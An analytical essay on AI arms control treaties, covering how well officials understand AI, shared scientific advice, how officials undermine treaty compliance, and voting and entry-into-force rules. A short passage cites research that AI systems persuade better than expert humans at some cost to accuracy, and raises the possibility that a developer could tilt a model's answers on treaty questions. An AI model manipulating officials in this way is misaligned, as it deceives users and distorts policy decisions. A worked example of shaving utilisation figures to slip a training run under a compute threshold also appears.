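There is little direct evidence about officials and AI, and none of it concerns votes on an arms control treaty. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran the most relevant experiment. Working with an AI policy organisation, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators and randomly varied the message. Legislators engaged more with messages that contained either expert information or a story than with plain messages, and stories increased engagement about as much as expert information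 did. Because the experiment measured engagement, it doesn't show what legislators learned from the messages.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 American local officials for *What Influences Attitudes about Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2021) and found that those who had used ride-sharing apps were more supportive of self-driving vehicles. Familiarity with a technology may therefore make officials more comfortable with it, but that comfort does not mean they understand its risks.

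More information may also fail to correct a mistaken belief. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret simple figures comparing public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing views, and giving them more evidence made this worse. However, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021) found that telling Brazilian mayors about research on tax reminder letters raised the share of municipalities using them by 10 percentage points. Unlike an AI treaty, though, reminder letters were cheap and uncontroversial.

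Campaigners report larger effects from briefing politicians. ControlAI, which wants binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, says it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that very few were up to date on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its call for regulation. These are ControlAI's own figures, and it had no comparison group. Those who accepted a meeting may already have been worried about AI, and signing a statement commits a politician to much less than voting for a treaty.

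Small states have the fewest specialists. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, found that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and only seven countries took part in all of them. There seems to be no public count of the technical experts each state sends to talks on AI, but a diplomat who covers several subjects alone cannot check a clause on training compute. Such delegates often follow a regional group or a trusted larger state. That can be a sensible use of limited time, but they may then repeat the larger state's mistakes.

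Legislatures in rich countries can also lack technical advice. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it as part of wider budget cuts. Sykes believes that its absence made the technical issues harder to analyse when the Senate voted on the test ban treaty in 1999. This can explain only part of the difficulty, because senators could still read the office's long 1988 report on the seismic verification of test bans, although they no longer had its staff to answer specific questions in the week before a vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019 and could do some of that work for an AI treaty.

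### Shared scientific advice on AI

Two international bodies now summarise the science of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers to it. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. Two shorter updates appeared in late 2025 because a yearly report dates quickly.

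The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce an annual summary of the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot advise on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

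Both bodies should help officials most with the first of the four judgements, how large the risk is. A delegate from a small state can cite either without depending on an American or Chinese company. They are less useful for judging what a particular threshold would restrict or whether inspectors could detect a violation, because neither has the task of designing and testing a monitoring system. The seismologists' group had that task. No comparable group exists for AI, but governments could set one up before they agree on a treaty.

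American opposition makes the UN panel less useful as a shared source, since a senator who distrusts the UN can dismiss the panel's findings. It is too early to know whether either body has changed any government's position on a treaty.

### Advice from companies and from AI systems

Officials also ask AI companies for advice. The US Senate invited Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, among others, to advise it at its first closed forum on AI in September 2023. Officials have good reason to consult such people, but a company that wants to avoid a limit has reason to call it unworkable, and one that is ahead has reason to call its rivals' models dangerous. Advice from government agencies can be biased in the same way. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which opposed a test ban, announced that seismographs had not detected the Rainier nuclear test from more than 250 miles away. After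 scientists protested, it revised the distance to about 2,300 miles.

An official with no technical training can look for advisers who, like Bethe, concede points that hurt their own side. Government laboratories such as the UK's AI Security Institute provide another check by testing models themselves, though they often depend on companies for access.

Officials may also increasingly turn to AI systems for advice, particularly in small delegations that have to read long drafts overnight. A system that explains a clause accurately could narrow the gap with larger states, but it could also mislead users without their noticing. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional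 canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

An AI system that can win debates and raise donations may still be unable to change the vote of a delegate who has instructions and colleagues. But an official who asks an AI system whether a treaty is wise is consulting the product of a company that the treaty might restrict. No public evidence shows that a developer has tilted its model's answers on this subject, but a single user would find it hard to tell if one had.

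A little knowledge may not protect people from trusting AI systems too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, but a minister who has had one short briefing could well be in the middle group.

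### Does better understanding raise participation?

Officials who understand AI will not necessarily want to limit it, although supporters of AI treaties often assume they would. Suppose a briefing convinces an official that AI is twice as important as he had thought. If that doubles the value of a treaty that both sides keep (B), the value of keeping a lead (A) and the loss from a rival's cheating (C), the threshold in the condition for joining stays at 73 per cent, so he cares much more about the decision but has no more reason to join.

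The threshold changes only if a briefing changes some of these values more than others. If the official learns mainly that developers could lose control of their systems, B might rise from 10 to 20 while the others stay the same, and the threshold would fall to 55 per cent. If he learns mainly about military advantage, A would rise and so would the threshold. Two accurate briefings could therefore lead the same official to vote differently.

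There is historical evidence for the second effect. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by the British company DeepMind, defeated the world's best players of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called this China's "Sputnik moment", and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan had other causes and was probably being prepared before the final match, but learning what AI could do evidently didn't make Chinese leaders want to limit it.

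The test ban debate shows that people can fully understand a technology and still disagree about policy. Teller and Bethe were both leading nuclear physicists with access to the same secrets, yet they gave opposite advice for years. Better knowledge mainly narrowed what people could reasonably argue about. By 2012 a senator had little support for claiming that a country could hide a 70-kiloton test, but could still worry about tests below one kiloton.

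Researchers could test the claim by giving randomly chosen legislators a briefing on loss of control, on military competition or on how monitoring would work, and then asking them all about the same draft treaty. If only the monitoring briefing changed their support, that would suggest that doubts about cheating had kept those legislators from supporting the treaty.

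## How officials can undermine an agreement their state has joined

A government that joins a treaty has to rely on people who did not negotiate it to carry it out. Ministries write the rules, regulators apply them, local officials visit the sites, and companies supply most of the facts. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the government) gives a task to an agent (such as a city inspector) who has other interests and knows things the government cannot easily check.

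Suppose an official could make a report to the capital look better than the truth. The official would gain G, perhaps a promotion or the gratitude of a large local employer, but would lose F if someone found out, which happens with probability q. Softening the report pays when

G > q × F

If an official gains 10 (G) by hiding a bad result and faces a penalty of 50 (F) if caught, honesty is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. If the government starts demoting officials for bad results, the gain from hiding them increases. If G rises to 20, the chance of detection has to exceed 40 per cent for honesty to remain the better choice. A government that demands good results without checking the figures may therefore get less honest reports.

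Implementation can also fail when nobody gains from the failure. An agency with three inspectors for 300 sites will miss violations even if its staff are honest.

### Following one declaration

Suppose an AI arms control treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations. The developer reports the run to a local authority, which checks the site. A national regulator decides whether the run must be declared, and a ministry removes secrets from the file and sends it to the treaty body.

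Developers can estimate the size of a run from their hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 32 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they carry out about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer has used another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate training data, but leaves these out because the rules are vague. The local authority wants the data centre to expand, so it accepts the company's suggestion that utilisation was 36 per cent, which puts the total just under 10²⁵. The regulator files the run as exempt and the treaty body never hears of it. The true figure was 1.3 × 10²⁵, but any lie would be hard to prove.

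| Who handles the declaration | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Developer | Splits one run into several, or leaves out part of the computation |
| Local authority | Accepts a convenient estimate, postpones a visit or warns the company about it |
| National regulator | Lacks staff to check the figures, waits for a missing rule, or calls the run exempt |
| Ministry that deals with the treaty body | Withholds details as military or commercial secrets, or sends the file late |
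| Treaty body | Accepts an incomplete file and does not follow it up |

If each of the four handovers works nine times in ten, a complete declaration reaches the treaty body on time only about two times in three. Having fewer handovers helps. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a model that crosses its compute threshold to notify the European Commission directly within two weeks.

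### American declarations under the chemical weapons treaty

The United States helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its chemical industry campaigned for ratification. But the government was almost three years late in declaring the country's commercial plants to the OPCW, which runs the convention's inspections. The dates below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*.

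| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The convention enters into force | April 1997 | |
| An implementing law takes effect | October 1998 | 18 months |
| President Clinton orders agencies to draft rules | June 1999 | 8 months |
| The Commerce Department issues final rules | December 1999 | 6 months |
| Companies' deadline for declaring to Commerce | March 2000 | 3 months |
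| State Department's target for sending the first declarations to the OPCW | April 2000 | 1 month |

The longest delay came before any regulator could act. Commerce had no authority to demand declarations from private companies until Congress passed a law, according to the preamble to its rules in the Federal Register (1999). Congress had attached an earlier version of that law to a bill on sanctions over missile aid to Iran, but Clinton vetoed that bill in June 1998 for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons.

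The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned for American plants in 1999 to other countries, which annoyed governments whose own industries received more visits as a result. Even after issuing its rules, the US Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. It would receive only one team at a time, with at least a week between visits. If each visit lasted four days, that would allow at most 33 a year.

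The United States was not alone. When the convention had 108 parties, only 78 had submitted declarations, and nearly half of those were late, according to the Arms Control Association.

The American law also contains two exceptions. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The Code also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, a condition the Senate attached when it approved the treaty. The convention gives governments no general right to refuse inspections, and an American draft from 1984 had expressly ruled out such a right. As far as is publicly known, no state has requested a challenge inspection, the short-notice visit where a refusal would matter most. But a country that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite the American law as a precedent.

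The United States and Russia then both missed the April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. *Train Wreck* (Koplow, 2013) called this a blatant violation of a fundamental obligation. Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Part of the American delay came from residents who feared incinerator fumes and from members of Congress who made the army develop other methods. These objections were legitimate, but they helped keep the country in breach of the treaty for eleven years.

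Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, expects an AI agreement to bind democracies, where compliance would be "genuine and observable", but to be optional for authoritarian states. The chemical weapons record suggests that a democracy's compliance is observable, but not that it is genuine. The United States broke its obligations repeatedly. Its openness let anyone follow the breaches in public laws, budgets and congressional hearings, but did little to prevent them.

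### Missing authorities and changing orders

A more recent example is the EU's AI Act, which required each member state to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had named both required authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither.

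EU legislators have since postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The missing authorities have therefore done less harm than they might have, but states that missed the first deadline have also faced few consequences.

The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a slow national government cannot delay enforcement. Of the Act's rules, these are the closest to the limits in an AI arms control treaty. The Commission's AI Office, which carries out this enforcement, answers to the Commission's political leadership and is not an independent regulator.

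In the United States, a regulator's instructions can change with the president. Koonin notes that Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI standards in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, under an order that expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. An American government that joined a treaty on training would first need a law giving an agency that authority. The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports to Megaspeed suggests that legal authority alone would not be enough.

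### A critique of "A Narrow Path"

*A Narrow Path* is a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. It calls for a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence and licences for models above certain compute thresholds. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it. They could stop training runs, revoke licences and break up companies.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this design would fail in China. It is one author's analysis, written for a short research sprint and based on other people's studies. It says Chinese regulators cannot be independent because they answer to a party leadership that may put growth or prestige ahead of the rules. It also describes a scenario in which local officials, who gain from investment and rapid growth, protect a favoured AI company by softening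 safety assessments or delaying inspections. The essay names iFlytek in Anhui province as a company with strong regional backing, but it doesn't claim that anyone has distorted a report for iFlytek.

The essay gives two main examples of dependent regulators. One, which fits the argument well, is the electricity regulator that China set up in the early 2000s. The government's economic planners kept control of prices, and the leadership abolished the agency in 2013.

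The second example is the financial company Ant Group's cancelled share sale in 2020. The essay counts it as regulatory capture, by which it means regulators serving political or industry interests instead of their stated goals. Here the interests were political, because central authorities wanted to stop the sale after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation. The essay attributes the suspension to the securities regulator, although the Shanghai Stock Exchange announced it. The case shows that Chinese regulators follow political direction, which can make them stricter as well as more lenient.

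### What happened to China's pollution data

The essay's evidence for local distortion is air pollution in Hebei and Shandong, where it says local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. It also says this changed only when the central government sent inspectors who bypassed the local governments. Research supports the first claim but not the second.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence. Before about 2013, Chinese city environmental bureaus collected pollution readings and passed them to Beijing, which did not validate them. The government then had the monitors send their data to Beijing in real time. The researchers compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose immediately by an amount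 equal to 35 per cent of the later average. The instruments had not changed and satellite data showed no sudden worsening of the air, so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution.

One way to do this was to drop the worst readings. Under the old rules, a daily average needed only 12 hours of data. Suppose the level is 60 for half the day and 140 for the other half, so the true average is 100. An official who used only the clean hours could report 60. The new system requires 20 hours, so the lowest average the official could report this way is 92.

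Most of this improvement came before the first full round of central inspections in 2016 and 2017, so inspectors cannot have caused it. Cheating also continued after monitoring was automated. During a smoggy winter, a district environmental chief in Xi'an told a subordinate to "use whatever measures possible" to lower the readings. The subordinate stuffed cotton into the monitoring equipment, and both men went to prison, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). Radio Free Asia's *China Fraud Case Raises Smog Suspicions* (2016) reported that the central ministry directly administered one of the Xi'an stations where tampering took place.

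In Linfen, people tampered with six automatic air-monitoring stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reports that the ministry had summoned the city's government over pollution in January 2017, and that in March the head of its environmental bureau asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The formula above would predict this sequence, because pressure from the capital had made good figures more valuable.

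Studies of the central inspections disagree about how much they reduced pollution. Wu, in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, found that month-long crackdowns cut pollution around coal power plants by 35 to 39 per cent, but that it gradually returned to earlier levels, and did so faster around plants whose owners outranked the city government in the state hierarchy. A second round two years later had less effect, apparently because managers had learned they could wait for the inspectors to leave. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found lasting reductions, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant effect on sulphur dioxide and called the inspections' overall effectiveness rather limited.

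All this evidence concerns officials whose main incentive was a pollution target, and a pollutant that outsiders can also measure. A city that hosts an important AI developer may have more to gain from a false report, and outsiders cannot use satellites to measure how large a training run was.

### When the leadership cheats

In the cases so far, the national leadership either wanted the rule kept or did not make it a priority. By contrast, the Soviet government itself violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. At about the time it joined, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared agents including anthrax, plague and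 smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. Some Western scientists believed it, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible after Soviet doctors presented their evidence in 1988. He later led a team to the city and reported in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

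The Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme in detail. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggest that Soviet officials may have believed that the United States, which had ended its offensive programme in 1969, was also cheating. If so, bad information among senior officials contributed to the violation, but it was still deliberate policy.

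### Telling the two apart

A treaty body can't tell from a single false report whether a city official or a president is behind it, but the pattern of false reports across a country can help. Greenstone and colleagues estimated misreporting of pollution separately for 74 Chinese cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33, with more of it in poorer and more polluted places. Local incentives explain this unevenness better than an order from the capital would.

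The government's reaction to a violation can also help show whether it was involved. The Chinese authorities acted against the illegal producers of CFC-11, whereas the Soviet authorities took away hospital records after Sverdlovsk. But a leadership can also tolerate local cheating because it benefits from the results, and it may never have to issue a written order that a defector could reveal.

Mistaking either cause for the other does harm. A leadership that wants to comply needs information and help, and a public accusation may push it to defend the officials it would otherwise punish. But if the leadership is cheating, it will use offers of help to gain time, so other parties need evidence from outside its control and penalties they are willing to impose.

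### Do the proposed remedies work?

Inspection by the central government is a suitable remedy when local governments fail to enforce an agreement, provided that it is continuous. Pollution that returns after a crackdown will fall again at the next one, but a model that a company trains between inspections will still exist when the inspectors return. Large training runs can finish within months, so a campaign every two years would miss most of them. Wu's results also suggest that inspectors need authority over companies that outrank local government. If the national leadership itself is cheating, central inspection is useless or worse, because the inspectors work for that leadership. For example, strong control from Moscow helped to keep Biopreparat secret.

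Technical assistance works best where officials lack skills or staff. In 2003 the OPCW's members agreed to help one another set up national authorities and draft laws. By the end of the decade nearly every member had an authority, although only about half had laws covering all the main obligations. Training would have helped the United States little in 1998, because its officials knew what to do but had no law that let them do it.

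*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* suggests using assistance as a polite way to watch local officials. This could work while the host government welcomes it. But if the host discovers a hidden purpose, it and other countries may refuse future offers. Agreeing openly that trainers will report what they see seems safer.

Assistance may also help after a state's leaders have changed their policy. In the 1990s, Kazakhstan's new government wanted to get rid of a former Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, and the United States paid to dismantle it.

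The essay's third proposal is to accept that Chinese regulators will not be independent, but to insist that they be competent and open to verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry. There, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works with Chinese bodies within party-led ministries. This precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, decides which civilian plants to offer for IAEA inspection, and the agency inspects only a few of them. It shows that inspectors can work with a dependent regulator at sites the government is willing to show them.

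Still, an independent regulator may be the wrong thing to demand of China when democracies often do without one. The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* put the secretary of state, a member of the president's cabinet, in charge of American compliance. A competent regulator under political control can restrain a city or a company for as long as the leadership wants the treaty to work. Its competence is also easier to test than its independence. Other parties could give it the chip counts and running times from a trial run, ask it to recalculate the developer's total computation, and see whether it notices that someone has changed the utilisation figure from 40 to 36 per cent.

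## Treaty rules that stop one state or office from blocking or ending an agreement

Under some treaty rules, a government can openly and lawfully damage an agreement by withholding its consent or announcing that it will leave. This can do as much harm as officials undermining the treaty in secret, who risk exposure. Negotiators can write rules that remove these powers, but important states may then be less willing to join.

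### Consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision, so the risk of failure grows with the number of states. If each of the 128 parties to the CCW independently had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, the chance that at least one would block it would be about 72 per cent (1 − 0.99¹²⁸).

If all 128 states voted under a two-thirds rule, 43 would have to vote against the proposal to defeat it. Even if each state had a 20 per cent chance of voting against it, the proposal would fail less than once in a thousand times.

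But one power can press many governments at once, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose a major power opposes one proposal in ten, each other state then has a 40 per cent chance of following it, and nobody objects otherwise. Each of these other states opposes only 4 per cent of proposals on average. If they objected independently at that rate, about five states would oppose a typical proposal, and proposals would almost never fall short of a two-thirds majority. Because they follow the same power, about 50 states object when it does, and nearly one proposal in ten falls short.

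Majority voting therefore protects an agreement well against scattered objections, but much less well against a state that can threaten or reward dozens of others, as the United States did over the shipping framework. That state must still win over dozens of governments, whereas under consensus it could block the agreement with its own vote.

Defenders of consensus usually argue that powerful states take part because nobody can outvote them. A majority can adopt a text over a powerful state's objections but cannot make that state ratify it.

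### The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The parties to the CCW held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They had to decide whether to start negotiating rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

The preparatory work had taken years. In 2021 the parties told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group's next task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down"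 but said a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for such negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Geneva conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

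The conference stalled before noon on its first day because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The parties could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement. Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026) reported that Russia accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

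Russia had used the same tactic before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an annual meeting at which Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers. The parties met informally instead.

In 2026 Russia's objections led the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties never formally reviewed the convention, A News reported, and they excluded observers from many of the discussions. Russia therefore got much of what it wanted without the other parties' agreement.

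Accounts of the national positions differ in emphasis. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan for binding rules. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction. A Swiss report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stressed American opposition to a negotiating mandate. These accounts are compatible, since Russia held up the procedure while several governments opposed the substance.

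The evidence on timetables is weaker. Two unsigned summaries on the news aggregator Head Topics say that the United States proposed a five-year process. Only *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that the result would be non-binding. The other, *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, says that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. It also says that the talks ended on Friday without a decision, although the parties reached one early the next morning.

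China's position was unclear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told journalists that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". European states did not act as a bloc. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a treaty, while Switzerland chaired the conference.

Negotiators gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Since 2021 its task has progressed from "possible measures" to "elements" and now to an instrument. But the convention still works by consensus, so any party can block a binding protocol in 2028.

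Persuading Russia alone would not have been enough, because the United States or Israel could also have blocked a negotiating mandate. A two-thirds vote, which would have required 86 of the 128 parties, might have succeeded. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty during the conference, but that count may include states outside the CCW, as the coalition's August count did. Some supporters might also have changed their minds under pressure if their votes had mattered.

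Opposition to binding rules can be in good faith, since some governments think existing humanitarian law is adequate. At the 2021 review conference, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Afterwards, the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

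The parties could carry over the rules of procedure and observers' rights automatically from one meeting to the next. This would end the procedural disputes without changing the consensus rule on treaties, because a state that wanted to exclude observers would need everyone's agreement.

### Routes around a veto

Supporters of several earlier treaties got around a veto by moving the negotiations or the final vote elsewhere.

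| Treaty | What happened under consensus | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | India blocked the text in Geneva | Australia took it to the General Assembly |
| Landmine ban (1997) | CCW parties agreed only on restrictions | Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | CCW parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban | Norway started separate talks |
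| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text | The General Assembly adopted it |

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Delegates negotiated the treaty in Oslo, where they could adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left the process when the other states refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

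The Arms Trade Treaty sets rules for exporting conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on 28 March 2013, the last day of a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters then put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The Assembly needed to vote only once because the conference had already produced a nearly agreed text. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons do not yet have such a text, but the expert group's work could provide one. If a state blocks a binding protocol in 2028, supporters could take the draft to the Assembly. The October vote suggests they would have a comfortable majority there, though a government that votes for negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty.

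### What a treaty loses without the major powers

None of these routes makes a major power join. The United States, Russia, China and India remain outside the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 9* cites the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as another case in which states had to take negotiations outside consensus forums, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

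These treaties can still do good. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States has at times largely followed its rules without joining. Major powers sometimes join late. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, and China and France joined the NPT in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect.

The threat from a powerful neighbour outside a treaty can still lead members to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and all cited the Russian threat. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty that year.

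The effect of a major power's absence from a treaty depends on how each party's restraint reduces the danger. If 100 states would otherwise lay equally harmful minefields and 80 of them stop, the harm falls by 80 per cent. But a single developer could cause a catastrophe by building an uncontrollable AI system. If 98 states accepted a limit on training but the only two able to exceed it refused, the limit would achieve very little.

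A coalition without the leading powers therefore makes more sense for autonomous weapons than for a limit on advanced AI training. Parties could at least keep these weapons out of their own forces and restrict exports to states and armed groups that could not build their own. A training limit needs the United States and China, even if bringing them in takes longer or weakens the text.

### When a treaty takes effect

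The rule on entry into force can give individual states a new veto. In August 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September by 158 votes to 3, but the text required 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors, to ratify it before it could take effect. Nearly 180 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because some of the 44 have not.

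The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

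The list was meant to reassure nuclear powers that did not want to stop testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But requiring every listed state to ratify can block a treaty even when each state is very likely to do so. If each of 44 states independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only 41 per cent. If any 40 were enough, it would be over 99 per cent.

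One state can still block a treaty when entry into force depends on shares of a total rather than on named states. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36 per cent, did not ratify. This made Russia's 17 per cent indispensable, because the other industrialised countries together had only 47 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after agreeing terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization. The timing suggests that Russia used this leverage in those negotiations.

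A threshold based on compute could have the same effect. If one state held 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, any threshold above 40 per cent would give it a veto. That may be acceptable for a training limit if the treaty would be useless without that state. A treaty could sensibly name the United States and China for this reason, but naming thirty more states would give each of them a veto while adding little protection.

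### Commitments that depend on others

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a training limit before the other does, but each could ratify on the condition that its obligations begin only when the other has ratified.

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take effect only when every state in the region had joined and outside powers had accepted its protocols. But any state could waive these conditions and bring the treaty into force for itself immediately. Most did, so the treaty has operated among them since 1969. Brazil and Chile did not waive the conditions until 1994. Without the waiver, Cuba alone could have kept the treaty from taking effect until 2002, when it became the last state in the region to ratify.

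When each state's decision to join depends on how many others join, these conditions can form a chain in which one refusal keeps other states out. For example, one of ten states might join alone, another if one other state does, a third if two others do, and so on up to a state that needs nine others. If all are willing, all ten join. If the state that needs three others refuses altogether, the one that needs four can find only three, and nobody after it joins either, so the treaty has three parties instead of ten.

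This also shows where supporters should direct side payments. Replacing the state that refused would bring in the other six. Persuading the next state to accept three partners instead of four would add only that state, because the one after it needs five partners and would have only four. But governments have reason to exaggerate their conditions if they expect to be paid for relaxing them.

### Trade limits on states outside

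Parties can restrict trade with states that refuse to join, as they do under the chemical weapons and ozone treaties. Unlike a side payment, this pressure grows as more states join, because a state that stays out loses access to more of the market. Suppose a state would lose 20 units of benefit if it were cut off from all trade in AI chips, and joining would mean a net loss of 8. If its trade losses are proportional to the parties' share of the chip market, the restrictions should be enough to make it join only once that share exceeds 40 per cent.

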